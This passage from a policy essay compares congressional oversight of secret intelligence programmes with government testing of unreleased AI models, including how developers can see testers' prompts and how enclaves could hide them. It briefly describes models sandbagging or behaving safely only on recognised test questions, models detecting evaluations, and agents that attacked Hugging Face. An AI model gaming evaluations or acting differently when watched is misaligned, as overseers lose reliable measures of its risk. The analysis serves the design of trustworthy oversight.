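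The Los Angeles Times' *Leaders were told of CIA's methods* noted that the chart did not list the methods officers covered. But the Washington Times (2009) reported that, according to the released memo, officers had discussed waterboarding in detail. Pelosi pointed out that the CIA's new director, Leon Panetta, had conceded in a cover letter that the descriptions might be inaccurate. Panetta, a fellow Democrat, then told his staff that the agency's records from September 2002 showed its officers had briefed legislators truthfully. He left Congress to reach its own conclusions, according to JURIST's *CIA director says agency did not mislead Congress on interrogation techniques* (2009).

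Neither side produced a full account written at the time by someone independent of the CIA, and the surviving records belonged to the agency, whose candour was in question. A legislator's own notes, locked in the committee's safe, might have settled the matter without anyone else being told.

### The case for small briefings and the changes of 2010

The argument for telling few people is strongest when lives depend on keeping a secret for a short time. "The more people you tell, the more danger there is of losing life", one senior Republican remarked after the Iran mission. Panetta took a similar view at his confirmation and promised to discuss with committee leaders when to brief everyone else. The same reasoning applies when an enemy could identify a source from a single leaked detail.

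Supporters also argue that a few informed leaders can still have some influence. Hoekstra dismissed colleagues' claims of powerlessness as "nuts" and recalled complaining to Bush at least once and getting a policy changed. A small group is also quicker to assemble, although in an emergency the law already lets a president act first and put the finding in writing within 48 hours.

These arguments fit a rescue mission better than a wiretapping programme that ran for more than four years before the press revealed it. In 1991 the negotiators of the revised law expected the executive branch to restrict access among its own officials as strictly as it did in Congress. But soon after Bush first authorised the programme, Hayden explained it to 80 or 90 people in an NSA conference room. Those people had work to do on the programme, as did the legislators who were supposed to supervise it. Giving each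 of the two committees a cleared lawyer and a cleared engineer would have added four people.

In 2009 the House committee tried to take the decision away from the president by replacing the eight-leader provision with procedures that the committees would write. President Barack Obama's administration threatened a veto, and the House accepted a milder Senate version, which became law in 2010. A president must now give written reasons for restricting a notice. Within 180 days, the president must give every member of both committees either access to the finding or a statement of why the restriction remains essential. The president must also give the eight leaders written notice of significant changes to an operation.

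If such a deadline had applied to the wiretapping programme, the full committees would have been told of the programme, or given reasons for not being told, by late April 2002. But the deadline is part of the procedure for covert action, and Cumming had argued that the wiretapping was not covert action. David Petraeus, at his 2011 confirmation as CIA director, described the deadline as covering "any limited notification". Even on that broader reading, a president can extend the restriction by giving reasons. None of the changes Erwin lists gives a legislator the right to take notes or bring an adviser.

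### Whom AI testers may consult

Government testers of AI are better placed than Rockefeller was, because they are technicians and can run the model themselves. But if a model proposes an unusual way to grow a virus, for example, a tester may still need a virologist to judge whether it would work.

The announcements of the American agreements and the public descriptions of the British memoranda do not state whether either institute may show an unreleased model, or its results, to an outside specialist or a contractor. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act gives officials reason to be careful about sharing either one unless the developer consents. A contract might then hold a specialist to the same duty of confidence as the staff.

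Outsiders can join confidential work when the developer agrees. The UK institute studied data poisoning with Anthropic and researchers from the Alan Turing Institute, and METR took Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research into OpenAI's offices. Neither case shows what would happen if a tester wanted outside advice and the developer objected. Testers who have to ask permission also reveal what they suspect, for example by requesting to consult a virologist. Rockefeller had the same difficulty in 2003, when he had to explain his doubts to Cheney, one of the programme's chief defenders.

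Sharing between government agencies seems easier. An interagency group evaluates models under the US institute's supervision, and the institute already works with the NSA, according to Gold. But in 2026 the White House, rather than a developer, cut testers off from colleagues with clearances and relevant knowledge by telling the institute to stay out of interagency meetings.

The two institutes can share results with each other, at least when a developer cooperates with both, as OpenAI did for o1. It is unclear whether a developer must approve each exchange, or what the British institute shares with national security partners and other governments.

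In September 2026, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to delay British testing. This suggests that the British institute gets American models directly from their developers, not through its American counterpart. For some weeks, the British institute needed the developers' consent and, in practice, Washington's. It is not public whether the American institute could have shared a model, or its findings about one, with the British institute.

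### Classified benchmarks and the pool of experts

The June 2026 executive order restricts consultation, and no developer can waive the restriction. Because the order's cyber benchmarking is classified, anyone who wants to examine it in full needs a security clearance and an official's decision that they need the information. American clearances generally go only to citizens and can take months to get. Many people who understand frontier models well are foreign nationals, work for the developers or have never held a clearance.

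An outside researcher who could see a classified test might notice that its tasks were too easy, or that the model lacked a tool that any real attacker would have. Without access, the researcher cannot find such mistakes, and the government could rely on a wrong score when deciding whether to treat a model as dangerous.

Clearance alone may not be enough either. The White House controlled who could know about the wiretapping programme, and the people with access often lacked the relevant skill. The Justice Department knew by 2002 that the programme might affect its duty to disclose evidence in terrorism trials, but it gave no lawyer responsible for those prosecutions access until mid-2004.

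The White House's AI order could create a similar mismatch. Before deciding which models it covers, the NSA's director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and, as appropriate, other defence officials. The list includes nobody from outside government or from the Commerce Department, where the US institute's testers work, though the department is consulted on the wider programme. Agencies may share their assessments outside government, but if they do so mainly with developers, the experts best able to dispute a result will be those with a commercial interest in it.

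There are good reasons to keep such tests secret. Published questions can end up in a model's training data, which makes its score meaningless, and an attacker may learn something from a realistic hacking task. But an institute that controls its own secrets, as the British one does, can show them to a trusted professor under a confidentiality agreement, while the professor would need a clearance to see a classified test.

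Outsiders have one advantage over the legislators of 2001, because anyone can test a publicly released model and compare the results with what officials have disclosed. But they can test it only after release and with its safeguards in place, and they cannot test models such as Mythos 5.1, which only approved organisations may use. The order also has no equivalent of the 180-day rule, so agencies never have to inform more people or explain why they have not. A deadline for AI would have to be much shorter, because a developer may well replace a model within six months.

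## Senators who could not say what they knew about phone records, 2011 to 2015

Ron Wyden of Oregon and Mark Udall of Colorado, two Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee, were better informed than the legislators who sat through restricted briefings after 2001. They could read classified documents, question officials in closed session and discuss what they learned with each other. By 2011 they believed that the government had interpreted a surveillance law far more broadly than its wording supported and was misleading the public about it. They warned people for two years, but secrecy rules barred them from saying what the government was doing.

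Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the government seek a court order for business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The orders came from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. The government had persuaded the court that the law allowed daily collection of the phone records of millions of Americans with no known link to terrorism. The records showed whom people called, when and for how long.

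### The warnings of 2011 and 2012

Wyden had known about the secret interpretation since 2007. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record as *Ending Bulk Collection of Phone Records* (2013), he recalled that he and Senator Russ Feingold first wrote classified letters asking officials to publish it. Officials refused. In November 2009 the two men and Senator Dick Durbin complained in a public letter that most members of Congress lacked important information about the law, according to *Senators Press Holder to Declassify Key Facts about Patriot Act* (2009), from Wyden's office.

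On 26 May 2011, as the Senate was about to extend the Patriot Act for four years, Senator Ron Wyden warned that when Americans found out how their government had interpreted the law, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". The full text of his speech, published by his office as *In Speech, Wyden Says Official Interpretations of Patriot Act Must be Made* (2011), includes four earlier scandals. One was Project Shamrock, in which the NSA and its predecessor sometimes reviewed as many as 150,000 telegrams a month. Wyden added that he was not claiming any of these activities was still going on. A listener might have taken Shamrock as a clue to bulk collection, but the list also included secret arms sales to Iran, which did not involve surveillance.

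Udall came closer to the secret when he objected to the government's "unfettered" access to data such as "a cellphone company's phone records". A news report copied in Infowarrior's *There's a Secret Patriot Act, Senator Says* quoted an outsider who had concluded that the government was engaged in "some kind of bulk collection", perhaps of communication records. This guess was right, but no one could confirm it for another two years. The Justice Department referred reporters to testimony about hotel, car-rental and driver's licence records, which sounded like ordinary detective work.

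The two senators had also proposed an amendment requiring the attorney general to publish the government's reading of the law without describing any particular programme, but they withdrew it the same day. According to the Congressional Record's *Senate Colloquy on Secret Law* (2011), the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, agreed that they had raised a serious point but wanted to examine it inside the committee, and promised a hearing. The majority leader offered to help them get a vote by 30 September if the committee did not settle the matter. The Senate then extended the law to 2015.

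In September the interpretation was still secret, and the senators turned to correcting officials. They could call the Justice Department's public statements false as long as they did not reveal the truth. In a letter to Attorney General Eric Holder on 21 September, reprinted in *In Context* (Holan, 2013), they called it "highly misleading" for officials to compare Section 215 to a grand jury subpoena, which prosecutors use to demand records for a particular case. They also objected to a spokesman's claim that Section 215 was not "secret law".

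According to the public radio station KPCW, the department replied in October that Congress had known in detail about the classified uses of Section 215 and had renewed it anyway. That was true of members who had read the documents. But in their next letter, on 15 March 2012, Wyden and Udall told Holder that the documents were so highly classified that most members had no staff cleared to read them. The two senators were confident that most of their colleagues did not know what the documents contained.

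The senators also admitted in the March letter that they had at first been inclined to take the government's word for the importance of the "intelligence collection operation", but had become increasingly sceptical of its value. They promised to give their reasons in classified correspondence. Two of the committee's most stubborn members had therefore begun by deferring to the agencies on whether the programme worked, while they disputed its legality.

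### Clapper's answer

In 2012 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told a hackers' conference that it was "completely false" that the agency had dossiers on millions of people. Wyden considered this misleading and wrote to intelligence chiefs for months asking them to clarify it. In WIRED's *Pro-Privacy Senator Wyden on Fighting the NSA From Inside the System* (2014), he said he decided to ask in public only after private requests had failed. His staff sent the question to James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, a day ahead. Wyden said he would have dropped it if Clapper had objected.

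At the hearing on 12 March 2013, Wyden asked whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and then "Not wittingly."

Wyden knew this was untrue. His staff telephoned Clapper's office to ask for a correction, and Clapper's staff privately acknowledged the error soon after the hearing. Clapper (2013) confirmed this in a letter of apology to Feinstein in June, writing that he had been thinking about the content of communications and "simply didn't think of" Section 215. That may explain the answer, though he had received the question in advance. But the answer stood for three months after his own staff knew it was wrong, a delay he attributed to the programme still being classified.

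The rest of the committee also knew the answer was false. *The Clapper “Lie,” and the Senate Intelligence Committee*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, argues that the members became complicit in deceiving the public. It suggests they could have announced that the hearing record contained errors and should not be relied on, without saying which statements were wrong. Reporters would have tried to identify those statements, and Wyden's question was an obvious candidate. Still, the announcement itself need not have revealed any detail of the programme, and the members chose to leave a false statement on the record.

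### Four ways to disclose

The Constitution's speech or debate clause protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say during legislative work. Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska relied on it on the night of 29 June 1971, when he convened a subcommittee on public buildings, read aloud from the Pentagon Papers (a secret history of the Vietnam War) and put all 47 volumes into the record (U.S. Supreme Court, *Gravel v. United States*). The court held in 1972 that the clause protected the reading but not his arrangements with a private publisher (LexPlug, *Gravel v. United States*). Wyden could therefore have described the phone programme on the Senate floor without fear of prison, but passing documents to a newspaper would have been much riskier.

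Gravel thought he should have done so. He told Demos, a think tank, that Wyden and Udall were "extremely fine Senators" but lacked the guts, because a senator is "part of the club" and feels pressure from other members. Kwak likewise explains the behavior of bank regulators by shared identity. That explanation doesn't fit Wyden very well, since he spent years irritating the club's leaders in public. His own reason was that he would be more valuable "in the room rather than outside".

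The clause protects a senator from prosecution, but the Senate can still punish its own members. WIRED reported that Wyden and his staff expected him to lose his committee seat and his access to secrets, and probably to face expulsion. Expulsion seems unlikely, because it takes a two-thirds vote and has been rare. The Congressional Research Service's *Expulsion and Censure Actions Taken by the Full Senate Against Members* (2008) lists only 15 expulsions up to that year, 14 of them in the Civil War period. Losing the committee seat was a more realistic threat and enough to deter him.

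The Senate also has a lawful procedure for publishing secrets against a president's wishes, adopted in 1976. Point of Order's *A Closer Look at the Senate’s Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014) sets out the steps:

1. The Intelligence Committee votes that disclosure would serve the public interest.
2. It consults the majority and minority leaders, and then notifies the president.
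3. The president has five days to object, personally and in writing, and must certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure. If he does not object, the committee may publish.
4. If he does object, the committee or the two leaders acting together may refer the dispute to the full Senate, but nobody has to.
5. The Senate debates a referred dispute in closed session and votes in public by the ninth day, without revealing what the vote is about.

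Two dissenters could not get past the first step, because it required a majority of a committee whose chair defended the programme. As of 2014 the full Senate had apparently never voted under the procedure. An analysis written when the procedure was new, and released by the CIA, described it as about as good as the executive branch could have wanted. Members also cannot turn to the government's own appeals panel for classification disputes, which refused to hear a challenge from Senator Chris Murphy or any other member of Congress, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senator’s Challenge to War Powers Secrecy Blocked*.

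Wyden and Udall could still speak in closed sessions, and they often did. In 2011 they invited other senators to secure rooms and explained what the government was doing, and many of those senators then opposed the extension. They had more success with a second programme, which collected records of Americans' e-mails in bulk. For much of 2011 they pressed officials in closed committee sessions for evidence that it worked. By Wyden's account the officials could not produce any, and the government shut the programme down that year. He thought many of them had sincerely believed their claims about a programme that was "close to worthless". The NSA may have had other reasons for closing it, but this is the clearest result the two senators obtained before the leak.

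### What the warnings achieved before the leak

The public warnings achieved much less. Congress renewed the law, and the government released none of the court's opinions on it. A news summary carried by the Benton Institute, *With NSA revelations, Sen. Ron Wyden’s vague warnings about privacy finally become*, described Wyden's speeches as dire, vague and often ignored. Citizens who heard that people would be "stunned" could not judge whether that was true or know what to ask their representatives to change.

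A warning was more useful when it included a checkable fact. In 2012 Wyden got officials to declassify a statement that the secret court had, at least once, found some collection under a different law unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. *Secret Law*, a chronology of his statements, quotes the statement. The public learned from it that a judge had found a constitutional violation, but not who the target was or what method was used.

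Wyden's question to Clapper may have inadvertently done more than any of the speeches to make the collection of phone records public. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, later said that Clapper's statements had helped motivate him to leak (WKNO, 2013). On 5 June 2013 the Guardian published a court order leaked by Snowden, which required Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day.

Even then the senators had to wait for permission to discuss details. After officials declassified the existence of bulk collection, Wyden and Udall asked them to declassify whether it involved the records of "millions of Americans", according to *Wyden, Udall Question the Value and Efficacy of Phone Records Collection* (Senator Ron Wyden's office, 2013). MPR News reported that Feinstein and the House speaker, John Boehner, defended the surveillance and called the leaker a traitor (*Senate critic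 says intelligence chief contradicted himself*, 2013). But in July more than 200 members of the House voted to end the phone programme, and the measure only narrowly failed.

### What followed disclosure

Three official bodies then largely vindicated the senators. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Three of its five members also considered the programme unlawful and recommended ending it. Two years earlier, Wyden and Udall could tell the public only that they were sceptical of the programme's value.

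In May 2015, in a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union, a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The government argued that Congress had approved its interpretation by renewing the law, much as the Justice Department had told the senators in 2011. The judges rejected this argument because the public and many members of Congress had not known about the programme.

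Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act the following month. It ended the NSA's bulk collection under Section 215. Phone companies kept the records, and the government could request those linked to a specific search term. The act also required officials to review the secret court's significant opinions for release. *Wyden Calls for Permanent End to NSA Phone Records Program*, issued by Senator Ron Wyden's office in 2019, pointed out that the NSA had admitted taking in more than half a billion phone records under the reformed system.

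### Wyden's warnings in 2026

Wyden was still using the method more than a decade later, and by then journalists called it "the Wyden siren". On 4 February 2026 he published a letter to the CIA's director. It said only that he had sent the director a classified letter expressing "deep concerns about CIA activities". According to Common Dreams (2026), a spokesperson told reporters that the committee's vice chair, Mark Warner, shared many of those concerns. Support from a second member who has seen the same material makes such a warning more credible, but it gives the public no more information.

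In a speech in March, Wyden said the government was relying on a secret interpretation of Section 702, the law under which the NSA collects foreigners' communications and, with them, some of Americans'. He said Americans would be "stunned" that declassifying it had taken so long. Techdirt's *The Wyden Siren Goes Off Again* compared the speech with the one from 2011. The same month, the surveillance court issued a secret opinion that, according to Wyden, described serious abuses.

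He had more leverage this time because the law was about to expire. In April he refused to consent to a 45-day extension until the committee's leaders agreed to ask for the opinion's release. The Intercept's *Ron Wyden Is Pissing Off the NSA’s Biggest Backers* (2026) reported the angry exchange that preceded the deal. The committee's chair, Tom Cotton, accused him of "distorting highly classified material in public" and warned of "consequences".

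The administration did not release the opinion. On 3 June Wyden (2026) told all senators that a classified letter describing its findings was available in the Senate's security office. Two days later the Senate defeated a bill to renew the law by 52 votes to 47, and the law lapsed that month. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) attributed the collapse in Democratic support to Trump's choice of a loyalist to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, though Wyden's letter may have changed some votes.

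Collection may continue under existing court orders until 17 March 2027. The legal deadline for declassifying the opinion passed in September, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026). On 24 November the privacy group EPIC sued to obtain the opinion.

### The case for keeping the secret

Cotton's complaint deserves to be taken seriously because nobody outside can check a vague warning, and a colleague who thinks it exaggerated cannot rebut it without revealing the secret. Feinstein had seen the same material as Wyden and Udall and drawn the opposite conclusion. If each member could publish secrets on their own judgement, the least cautious of them would decide what stayed secret, and agencies would have good reason to tell the committees less. A mistaken disclosure could also get someone killed. Durbin feared this before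 the invasion of Iraq, according to Gravel, and so kept quiet about classified testimony that he thought contradicted the president's public case for war.

This is a strong argument against publishing sources and methods. It is weaker against publishing the government's reading of a public statute, which is what Wyden and Udall asked for. They accepted that operations should stay secret, and their amendment would have protected that secrecy. The argument also does not justify leaving a false public statement uncorrected. The senators were probably right to obey the rules in 2011, when the Senate had a lawful procedure and they might still have persuaded the committee. By the spring of 2013 they had tried almost everything open to two members without a majority, and it is hard to say what more patience would have gained.

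AI testers have fewer options than senators. The speech or debate clause does not cover officials at the US institute, so its staff had no protected forum in which to object when the White House halted the institute's public reports. An official could in principle copy Wyden and announce only that the institute had sent a developer an urgent private warning. But this would alarm the developer's customers without telling them what to avoid, and the developer might have to reveal a dangerous detail to defend itself. METR's notes on redactions are fairer to customers and developers because they accompany a stated conclusion. Wyden could not state his conclusion because it was classified.

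## The CIA's search of Senate investigators' computers, and what developers can see of AI tests

While Wyden and Udall were warning the public about phone records, staff of their committee were investigating the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. They read the agency's documents on its own computers, and in January 2014 the CIA searched the part of the network it had set aside for them. A developer that hosts a model during a government test is in a similar position, because every question the testers ask passes through its machines.

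### A reading room run by the CIA

The investigation grew out of the CIA's destruction of its interrogation videotapes. When this became public, Hayden told the committee that written cables recorded what the tapes had shown. Two committee staffers read the cables on nights and weekends for months, and reported that the interrogations were far harsher than the CIA had described. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate the whole programme.

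Dianne Feinstein, who later defended the NSA's phone programme, chaired the committee. Feinstein (2014), in *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*, told the Senate that the committee had wanted the documents delivered to its own offices, as in earlier investigations. Leon Panetta, the CIA's director in 2009, instead offered to make them available at a secure site in northern Virginia. The committee accepted, and its staff received 6.2 million pages there over the following years.

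In a letter on 2 June 2009, Feinstein and the committee's vice chair asked for a stand-alone computer system with a drive separate from the CIA's networks. The only CIA employees with access would be IT staff, who could not share its contents with colleagues without the committee's permission. Panetta replied two days later that other CIA staff would also need access, for example to load documents, and left any remaining problems for the two staffs to resolve. Nobody signed a final agreement, according to the CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2015), which gives the fullest account of the network.

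The CIA owned all the equipment, and Senate staff could use it only inside the building. The agency divided a single network with access permissions instead of building the stand-alone system. This made it easier to pass documents to the committee but let the CIA's IT staff see everything. The agency's security software recorded nearly all activity on the Senate side. At each login, Senate staff clicked through a warning that the agency might monitor them and that they had "no expectation of privacy". They wrote their notes and drafts on this network, so the CIA held the investigators' work as well as the evidence.

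### Documents that disappeared in 2010

In May 2010 the staff noticed that they could no longer open some documents they had already received. By Feinstein's account, CIA personnel first denied removing anything, then blamed IT contractors, and then claimed that the White House had ordered the removal, which the White House denied. She learned that the agency had withdrawn about 870 documents or pages in February and about 50 more in May.

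The CIA's board reported that 926 documents were removed in May. It said the agency had mistakenly mixed them in with the committee's files before anyone had checked whether the president might withhold them under executive privilege. After a White House review, the agency returned most and kept the rest.

The White House counsel promised there would be no more unauthorised access or removals, and a senior CIA official apologised. Feinstein considered the matter closed. But the staff had discovered the removals only because they knew which documents to look for. If the agency had removed a document before anyone on the committee's side had opened it, the staff would probably never have noticed.

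### The Panetta Review and the search

On 9 November 2010 a Senate staffer searching the committee's side of the network found drafts of what became known as the Panetta Review, according to VICE News. CIA employees had written them to summarise the documents going to the committee. Feinstein said the drafts acknowledged significant wrongdoing by the agency. The staff printed and copied some of them. Most of the originals later disappeared from the network, and Feinstein believed the CIA had removed them too.

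It is still unclear how the drafts reached the committee. Feinstein did not know whether the CIA had supplied them deliberately, a whistleblower had done so or someone had made a mistake. The CIA suspected that the staff had reached files on its side of the network through a fault in the search tool, which the agency had installed at their request. emptywheel (2015) quotes the inspector general's finding that the fault was real and lasted until April 2013. The inspector general found no evidence that the staff had deliberately exploited it before the CIA confronted them. The staff had complained in November 2012 that the tool was indexing their own work.

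The committee approved its 6,300-page study in December 2012. The CIA's official response six months later disputed findings that, by Feinstein's account, its own review had accepted. Committee staff then took a printout of part of the review to a safe in the Senate. The 2009 letters required CIA reviewers to check papers before the papers left the building, but the staff redacted these pages themselves. Feinstein defended this, saying the agency had already destroyed videotapes and withdrawn documents.

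In November 2013 she asked the CIA for the complete review. The agency refused on 8 January 2014, but her request had helped convince one of its lawyers that the staff already had the drafts. The lawyer also noticed that the committee's report used similar language and that a staffer had mentioned seeing "the real response".

The CIA's board described three "looks" at the committee's files in January. Around 9 January, IT staff searched the network for file names that matched the drafts and found copies on the Democratic majority's drives. The lawyers then had the agency's monitoring team find out whether the committee's staff had opened or printed them. The team received written instructions to examine only those files and not go on a "fishing expedition".

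John Brennan, the CIA's director, ordered a halt on the evening of 14 January. The agency's Office of Security thought the order applied only to a joint inquiry he had proposed to the Senate, and went ahead with its own review. It searched all the majority staff's e-mails on the network by keyword and read some of them.

Brennan told Feinstein about the search on 15 January. She sent him 12 questions about who had authorised it and on what legal basis, and he had answered none by March. In February the CIA's acting general counsel reported her staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. He had been the chief lawyer for the unit that ran the interrogation programme, and the committee's study mentioned him more than 1,600 times. On 11 March Feinstein described all this on the Senate floor and called the referral "a potential effort to intimidate this staff".

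### Two inquiries with opposite conclusions

Brennan at first dismissed allegations of hacking as "beyond the scope of reason", according to Defense One (2015). But in July 2014 the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) concluded that five employees (two lawyers and three IT specialists) had improperly accessed the majority staff's drives. It also found that the IT specialists had shown a "lack of candor" in their first interviews, and that the criminal referral against the Senate staff had no factual basis and rested on inaccurate information from the two lawyers.

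The inspector general acknowledged there was no signed agreement, but thought the 2009 letters had created a common understanding that only IT administrators could enter the committee's drives, and only to run the network. The Justice Department declined to prosecute anyone at the CIA. Brennan's defiance "quickly collapsed" after the report, according to PBS's *Senate demands public accounting from John Brennan over CIA spying* (2014), and he apologised to Feinstein and the committee's senior Republican.

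Brennan then appointed an accountability board to consider discipline. According to a statement released by the CIA, its members were Evan Bayh, a former Democratic senator and the son of Birch Bayh; Bob Bauer, a former White House counsel; and three senior CIA officers. The board recommended no discipline for any of the five people whose conduct it reviewed.

The board argued that the CIA had a legal duty to protect its secrets and good reason to suspect a breach. The network held agents' true names and the locations of secret prisons. Monitoring had already caught misconduct by one staffer, who left the team. The agency had often searched the Senate side for its own documents, sometimes at the request of Senate staff. The board also thought it prudent to check first, since falsely accusing the Senate would have embarrassed the agency and damaged relations.

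This is a reasonable defence of looking for the file names, but a weaker one of what followed, because the CIA could have asked Feinstein how her staff had obtained the drafts. She said it never did. The board accepted that reading the e-mails was improper, though it counted only five and considered none important. It blamed poor communication, which is plausible since Brennan's order did not get through. But that failure happened inside the CIA, and the Senate had no means of enforcing the order.

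The two inquiries differed mainly over what the missing agreement meant. The inspector general considered the letters enough to bind the agency. The board saw no agreement on how to handle a suspected breach, so it asked whether a reasonable person might have acted as the five did under the agency's normal security practice. By the board's reading, a gap in the terms favoured the CIA, which ran the network and whose ordinary rules applied wherever the parties had not written others.

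The Senate also needed the CIA's help with its own inquiry. Its sergeant-at-arms needed the computers' activity logs to find out how the drafts had reached the committee. The computers had routinely overwritten their local copies, and the CIA supplied stored ones in July 2014, according to a HuffPost report quoted by emptywheel (2014).

The search did not stop the investigation, and the committee published its findings that December. Unlike a small testing institute that depends on a developer's consent, the committee had a constitutional position, a public platform and a chair willing to use both.

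### Later cases in Congress

Investigators can learn about an overseer's work without reading its messages. In 2017 the Justice Department began looking for the sources of classified information in several news stories. Prosecutors obtained communications records for two members of Congress and 43 congressional staffers, mostly showing whom they had contacted and when. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Department of Justice’s Issuance of Compulsory Process* (2024) found that prosecutors had selected most of the staffers because they had seen the information as part of their jobs shortly before it appeared in the press.

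The department also obtained 40 court orders barring phone and internet companies from revealing the demands, and extended some for up to four years. The inspector general found no political motive among the career prosecutors, and the staffers were almost evenly split between the parties. But he warned that the practice could discourage Congress from overseeing the executive branch, since even a list of contacts might expose a whistleblower. The department charged nobody with leaking in these investigations. It tightened its rules in 2023 and 2024.

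A simpler case followed in February 2026, when members of Congress read unredacted files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein on computers at the Justice Department. Attorney General Pam Bondi came to a House hearing that week with a printed list of Representative Pramila Jayapal's searches. Jayapal confirmed that the searches were hers, according to TIME (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Democrats want investigation of Bondi’s ‘spying’ on lawmakers’ Epstein search history* (2026) reported that she had used a login in her own name while someone sat behind her.

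The department replied that it logs all searches on its systems to protect victims' information, according to The Standing's *DOJ logged members of Congress's search histories* (2026). That might justify keeping the log, but it does not explain why the attorney general needed a copy at a hearing where Jayapal would question her. ABC News' *Speaker Johnson calls DOJ surveillance of members reviewing unredacted Epstein files* (2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, said the tracking was not appropriate and guessed it was an oversight. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2026) asked to read the files from the Capitol, without monitoring.

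### What a developer can see

In each of these cases, whoever ran the computers could watch the overseers and infer what they knew or suspected. The CIA could also remove evidence. Some European overseers avoid part of the problem by using their own access to inspect agencies' systems.

A developer that hosts a model has the same three powers during a test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers usually send their prompts through the developer's interface, which shows them to the developer in plain text. The developer can record each prompt and answer, withdraw the model early, or replace it with another version partway through.

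Suppose a government institute sends 1,000 prompts to an unreleased model. The first 600 test it ten times on each of 60 tasks, 20 each in hacking, chemistry and biology. The model fails almost everything in chemistry but completes one biology task in seven of its ten attempts. The testers use the other 400 prompts on that task, rewording it and trying to get past the model's refusals. The model helps in 120 of the 400.

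Anyone at the developer who read the log would have all 60 tasks word for word. They could also see what worried the testers, because the biology task accounts for only 10 of the first 600 prompts but all of the last 400. Since the log includes the model's answers, the developer could grade them itself and learn that the model had helped 30% of the time in the final round. It could then guess the main finding before the testers started writing their report.

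The log would not show how the testers graded doubtful answers, how much help they considered dangerous, or what an outside biologist had told them. If the developer kept only the time and length of each prompt, it would not know what the prompts were about, but it might still notice that the testers had changed their approach after the first 600 prompts.

The testers could disguise their interest by putting the same effort into one hacking task and one chemistry task. That would add 800 prompts, for a total of 1,800, which is a lot for a team that may have less than a week. The developer could also still see the model's answers.

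A developer could use this knowledge to repair the weakness before release, and it would normally see the findings eventually, as OpenAI did with o1. Logs also help it notice when someone has stolen a tester's password. But the developer could also block the 400 wordings in the log without fixing the underlying problem, or prepare a rebuttal while the testers were still working. Testers who know that the company can read every prompt may also defer to it by avoiding questions that would annoy it, and no draft report would show that they had done so.

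### Test questions in later training

If test questions get into a model's training data, the model's score on that test is meaningless. This seems to happen often. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and others, who found strong evidence of it in about half of the 31 models they studied. The research by Xu and others covered published tests, so it is not evidence that developers take questions from testers' logs.

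A developer could also benefit from a low score on a safety test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knew the questions could train a model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only when it met them. The same thing might happen by accident if a log of test prompts ended up in training data. A leak would also help a model detect that it was being evaluated. Newer models may have behaved better than Mythos 5 in the UK institute's tests because they detected the evaluation, though nobody has suggested that leaked prompts were the cause.

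The published accounts of how to protect test prompts describe no case of a developer misusing a government tester's logs, but this is only modest reassurance. Half of the contributors to *Double Blind Evals* work at Google, which develops frontier models. Misuse would also be hard for an outsider to detect, because a model that had trained on the test questions could score the same as one that had improved through honest repairs. The CIA's search became known because Brennan told Feinstein about it.

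### Four ways to hide a test

Much of the work on secure testing, including that of Hurel and colleagues, has focused on protecting the developer's model, but four safeguards could protect the testers.

| Safeguard | What it hides from the developer | What the developer can still learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promise not to keep logs | Prompts and answers once the test is over | Anything its staff or software read during the test | Testers must trust the promise, and nobody has a record if something goes wrong |
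| Separate accounts | The tester's identity, at best | Every prompt and answer | Of little use for unreleased models |
| Government-hosted weights | Prompts, answers and timing | Whatever the tester chooses to report | Secure computers, specialist staff and a risk of theft |
| Secure enclaves | Prompts and answers | That a test took place, and any result the tester agrees to share | Legal work, code review and trust in the hardware |

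Promises are the easiest option and are commonly used. Isaac, Messing and Lum of Google DeepMind wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that no-logging rules and contracts had "long kept external test prompts confidential". Trask and colleagues, in a paper the same three co-wrote, add that such rules could still fail to prevent an accidental leak. The CIA's lawyers also gave careful written instructions to protect the committee's work, but another office still read the e-mails.

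Keeping no records can also make a model's misbehavior harder to investigate. METR could investigate how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI had kept records of their work. If a model behaved as badly during a government test, investigators would want a log, though the testers could keep it instead of the developer.

A separate account under a neutral name can hide a tester who is using a public model, because one customer's questions are hard to pick out among millions. It offers little protection before release, when the developer knows who has access. A developer could let only a few named employees open the records of a tester's account. Fewer people could then misuse the records, but those employees could still read them.

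If the government ran the model on its own computers, the developer would see nothing. Testers already do this with models that anyone can download, including the Chinese ones the US institute has assessed. For closed models, the developer would have to hand over the weights, the numbers produced in training that make the model work. Anyone who stole them could run the model without paying and remove its safeguards. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights in readable form to keep a test secret.

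Moving the weights would instead require the developer to trust the government not to copy the model or use it for something else. After the export controls and secret rules of 2026, an American developer might hesitate to trust the government even if it trusted the testers themselves.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose owner cannot read what happens inside. Trask and colleagues describe a test in one roughly as follows:

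1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone check a signature from it.
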